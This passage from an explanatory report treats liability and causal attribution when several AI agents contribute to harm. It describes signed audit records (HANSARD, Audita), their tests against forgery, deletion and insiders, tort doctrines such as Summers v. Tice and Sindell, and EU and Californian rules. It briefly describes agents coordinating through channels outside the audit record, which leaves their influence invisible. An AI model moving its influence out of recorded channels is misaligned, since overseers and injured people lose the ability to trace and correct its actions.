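Sardianos and colleagues expect most real investigations to reach only E1. If the plant's own sealed log is the only evidence, an investigator could describe the five signals but not name the company as the principal behind them.

The organisation that deploys a system largely determines which tier an investigation can reach. Before the system starts, the organisation publishes a sealed statement of which channels it will record, which it knows it will not, and how long it will keep the records. A court can later use it to distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. If the organisation set up no sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, however thorough the investigation. The tiers protect people from confident but mistaken accusations,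 but they also give a company that fears blame a reason to record as little as possible, unless the law penalises missing records.

HANSARD is an untested architecture, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether it could keep up with a busy system at an affordable price. They would withhold tier E2 if unannounced changes to a closed model made replay meaningless. Nobody can call a record complete unless the list of unrecorded channels is accurate, because an effect that travels through a channel without a witness leaves no gap in any numbering.

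### Audita's signed record

Du and Chen built Audita as working software and tested it in simulations. Agents sign their own messages, and each message records its sender, its content, the earlier messages it acts on and the effect the sender intends. Du and Chen treat citing an earlier message as an admission that the agent acted because of it. Audita therefore relies more on the agents' own statements than HANSARD does, although it still uses replay to check a cause before reporting it.

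At regular intervals, the recorder computes one hash covering all recent messages. The machine's vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator would each hold a copy of that hash, so none of them could change the record unnoticed. An audit sorts messages into certified ones, suspect ones that fail a check, and missing ones that other entries refer to. Only certified messages can count against anyone.

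Du and Chen tested the same forgeries in a signed record and in a copy without signatures or seals. The forgeries never changed the verdict from the signed record. In the unsigned copy, they led to a verdict against an innocent party in all 450 trials.

Audita can't prevent someone from deleting evidence, but it can stop them from benefiting. Suppose agents A and B each sent a command that was enough to open a valve, so each has a grade of 1/2. Someone then deletes the record of B's command, and no one can tell from the remaining entries whether B sent it.

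| | Grade if B sent the command | Grade if B did not | Range Audita reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |

Audita reports these ranges and lists the missing message under B's name. The deletion widens the uncertainty, but it does not clear B or raise A's minimum grade. Across 450 simulated deletions, the reported range always contained the true grade, and Audita flagged every deletion.

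Insiders with valid keys can do harm without tampering with the record. Their own signed conduct can make an innocent party a real cause of harm, and no record can prevent this. But Audita finds a party culpable only if that party's own certified conduct broke a registered duty. In Du and Chen's 600 simulated insider incidents, the innocent party was always fully involved as a cause, but Audita never found it culpable and always identified the attacker.

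This protection depends on how strong the registered duties are, because a careless agent can comply with weak ones and escape a finding of culpability. Du and Chen also prove a limit that better drafting can't remove. Agents sometimes follow every rule and still make an honest mistake, so no standard based only on an agent's messages and inputs can both clear every agent that complied and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. To catch every harmful mistake, the auditor would have to know the right answer to the agent's task.

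The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

1. Investigators can re-run the system exactly.
2. All influence between the parties passes through the record.
3. Nobody steals a signing key, although the people who hold the keys may be malicious.

The second assumption is the hardest to check. A phone call to the valve's operator would violate it, and so would two agents influencing each other by changing something in the plant. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination out of the records, 0.157 of responsibility became invisible. Audita still assigned nobody too much responsibility in 1,200 simulated incidents, so its errors were missed causes. The 0.157 figure comes from one simulated arrangement, and a hidden channel in a real system could carry a larger or smaller share.

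Audita applies only to outcomes that become true at a particular moment, such as a person coming too close to a robot, so it also excludes cumulative harm with no threshold. The 400 controllers that each opened a valve slightly produced no such moment. An investigator could define one, for example when the release passes 1,000 litres, but Audita's exact calculation would take far too long with 400 interacting candidates.

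### Liability when the evidence runs out

Even a perfect record would not settle who is liable for the five-controller accident, because it would show five signals, none of which made a difference alone. Courts can handle this kind of redundancy with the NESS test or the rule for merging fires. They have developed several other rules for cases where one person's act was decisive but the evidence can't show whose, as well as a rule about who pays once several people are liable.

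Under that last rule, joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any of the defendants liable for the same harm, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. If five owners are liable for a loss of $500,000 and four are bankrupt, the fifth pays all of it. The rule protects the injured person from bankruptcies and from arguments over shares, but it doesn't help someone who can't show that any particular owner is liable.

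Alternative liability helps in some of those cases. The leading example is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. Both fired at a bird in his direction, and a pellet from one of their guns hit his eye, but nobody could show whose. Under the ordinary rule, Summers had to prove that a particular man more likely than not fired the shot, and the chance was about even for each man.

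The court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he had not caused it. Both had been negligent towards Summers, and together they had left him having to say which of them hit him. If one could escape liability because of the uncertainty, so could the other. The court also thought defendants usually have better access to the evidence. It cited its earlier decision about a patient who was unconscious during an operation and couldn't say which of the people involved had injured him.

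According to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, the rule applies only if the injured person shows that nobody but the defendants could have caused the injury. The claimant in *Summers* also proved that both men were negligent. Owning one of five suspicious AI agents would therefore not be enough to make someone liable.

Market-share liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and the women could not identify the ones that had supplied their mothers. The *Summers* rule didn't fit, because the actual suppliers might not have been among the few companies in court. By four votes to three, the court let such claims proceed if the defendants together had made a substantial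 share of the drug. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the doses the mother took.

Dividing damages by market share works well on average. A company that supplied 20% of an identical drug probably caused about 200 of 1,000 similar injuries, and paying a fifth of each claim costs it the same as paying 200 claims in full. But a claimant whose mother took that company's drug receives four fifths of her damages from companies that did not supply her mother.

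Later cases narrowed the rule. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that 10% of the national market was too little to count as a substantial share. Three years later, it held that each manufacturer owes only its own share, so the claimant bears the loss for any company that is bankrupt or missing from the case. The rule also depends on the products being equally dangerous. Copies of one AI model held by several companies might meet that condition. But if the companies have different models, one may refuse a request that another carries out, so market share would be a poor measure of the harm each company caused.

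A proportional rule would suit the case of the operators who approved releases on a controller's advice. At least one in six of those approvals was due to the advice, but nobody can tell which ones. If every approval led to the same loss, charging the principal a sixth of each loss would recover the minimum loss the advice caused. *Sindell* doesn't cover this case, because it concerned manufacturers of one product rather than influence on people's decisions.

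In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords relaxed the ordinary rule in English law. Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen. Medical science couldn't show which exposure had caused the disease. The court held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Unlike the rule in *Summers*, this one allows a claim even if some of the people who might have caused the disease are not in court.

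In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma the same year, so any liable employer can again be ordered to pay full damages. English courts treat *Fairchild* as a narrow exception for cases where science can't identify the cause. A claimant whose only difficulty is a poor log would probably not qualify, because the missing evidence could have been recorded.

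### The European Union's rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the directive would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and ask AI providers for evidence. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page reports that its internal market committee considered the law premature and unnecessary. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew it that October in *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

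Some of the same tools remain, for a narrower set of claims, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of negligence. It covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

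An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once they have shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court also has to make certain presumptions:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
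- It presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

If one company sold the valve and all five controllers as a single product, the injured people can sue over a defect in the whole product without singling out a controller. If five companies sold the controllers separately, the injured people need to show a defect in each controller whose maker they sue. Makers that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's actions do not reduce any maker's liability.

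But a maker could try to rebut the causal link by showing that the valve would have opened without its controller. The directive doesn't define "causal link", so this defence may depend on how national courts treat redundant causes.

The directive also leaves out many harms that AI agents could cause. It compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury and certain damage to property or data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, data used even partly for work, or purely financial losses, such as a fraudulent refund. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

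The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). The same minimum applies to the companies that provide the systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

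These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those linked to products under existing EU safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

Even then, the required logs could fall well short of HANSARD or Audita. Article 12 does not require signatures, numbered entries or an outside witness, so a company may be able to comply by keeping a log that it alone writes and stores.

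The six-month minimum is also shorter than the time people have to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company might lawfully have deleted the log before that person sues. The presumption for failing to disclose evidence may not help, because it applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years, even if the logs' contents are deleted sooner. A hash can show whether a surviving copy of a log is genuine, though it can't restore a deleted one.

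### California's rule on autonomous AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) identifies no case in which this defence had succeeded. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

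The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of AB 316 but feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. The final law expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

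AB 316 stops a company from defending itself by blaming its software. The owner of controller 1 therefore can't tell a Californian court that the AI acted by itself, but can still argue that the valve would have opened anyway. The committee's analysis confirms that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. A company can also still launder attribution, because that doesn't require blaming its software.

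### Who should have to prove causation

Suppose five companies each negligently ran an AI agent that could open a valve. One agent opened it and caused a loss of $100,000, but the evidence can't show which. Each company is equally likely to be responsible, and two are bankrupt.

| Rule | Each solvent company pays | The injured person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional liability | $20,000 | $60,000 |
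| Joint and several liability after the burden shifts | $33,333 | $100,000 |

The last row assumes that the three solvent companies split the damages equally. The ordinary rule leaves the whole loss with the only party who did nothing wrong. Under that rule, a principal also benefits from making its agents hard to tell apart, and nobody who holds useful evidence has a reason to produce it. If the companies have to disprove causation, each has a reason to keep a reliable record. The *Summers* court's point about access to evidence is especially strong here, since an injured person will rarely have the logs, the model or the means to re-run it.

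However, at least two of the three solvent companies would pay for harm that their agents did not cause. The dissent in *Sindell* objected that a manufacturer could have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury. The decision removed the need to connect a claimant's illness to a particular company, but she still had to prove that DES caused it. The law review note *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory* therefore goes too far in describing the decision as eliminating the causation requirement.

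Some honest defendants also can't disprove causation. A small company that supplied one controller may never have seen the plant's log, and an AI provider may have withdrawn the model an investigator would need to re-run. A broad rule could discourage useful redundancy if every supplier of a spare safety part risked paying for the whole accident. Requiring proof of negligence or a defect first, as *Summers* and the Product Liability Directive do, reduces this risk.

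The argument for shifting the burden of proof is therefore strongest against a principal that controlled the evidence, especially if it promised to keep a record and can't produce it. The argument is much weaker against a supplier that had no access to the record.

Shifting the burden of proof would not be enough in the original five-controller case, where the evidence is complete. If the court accepted the removal test, every owner could use it to disprove causation. The court would also have to use a test that recognises redundant causes, such as the NESS test.
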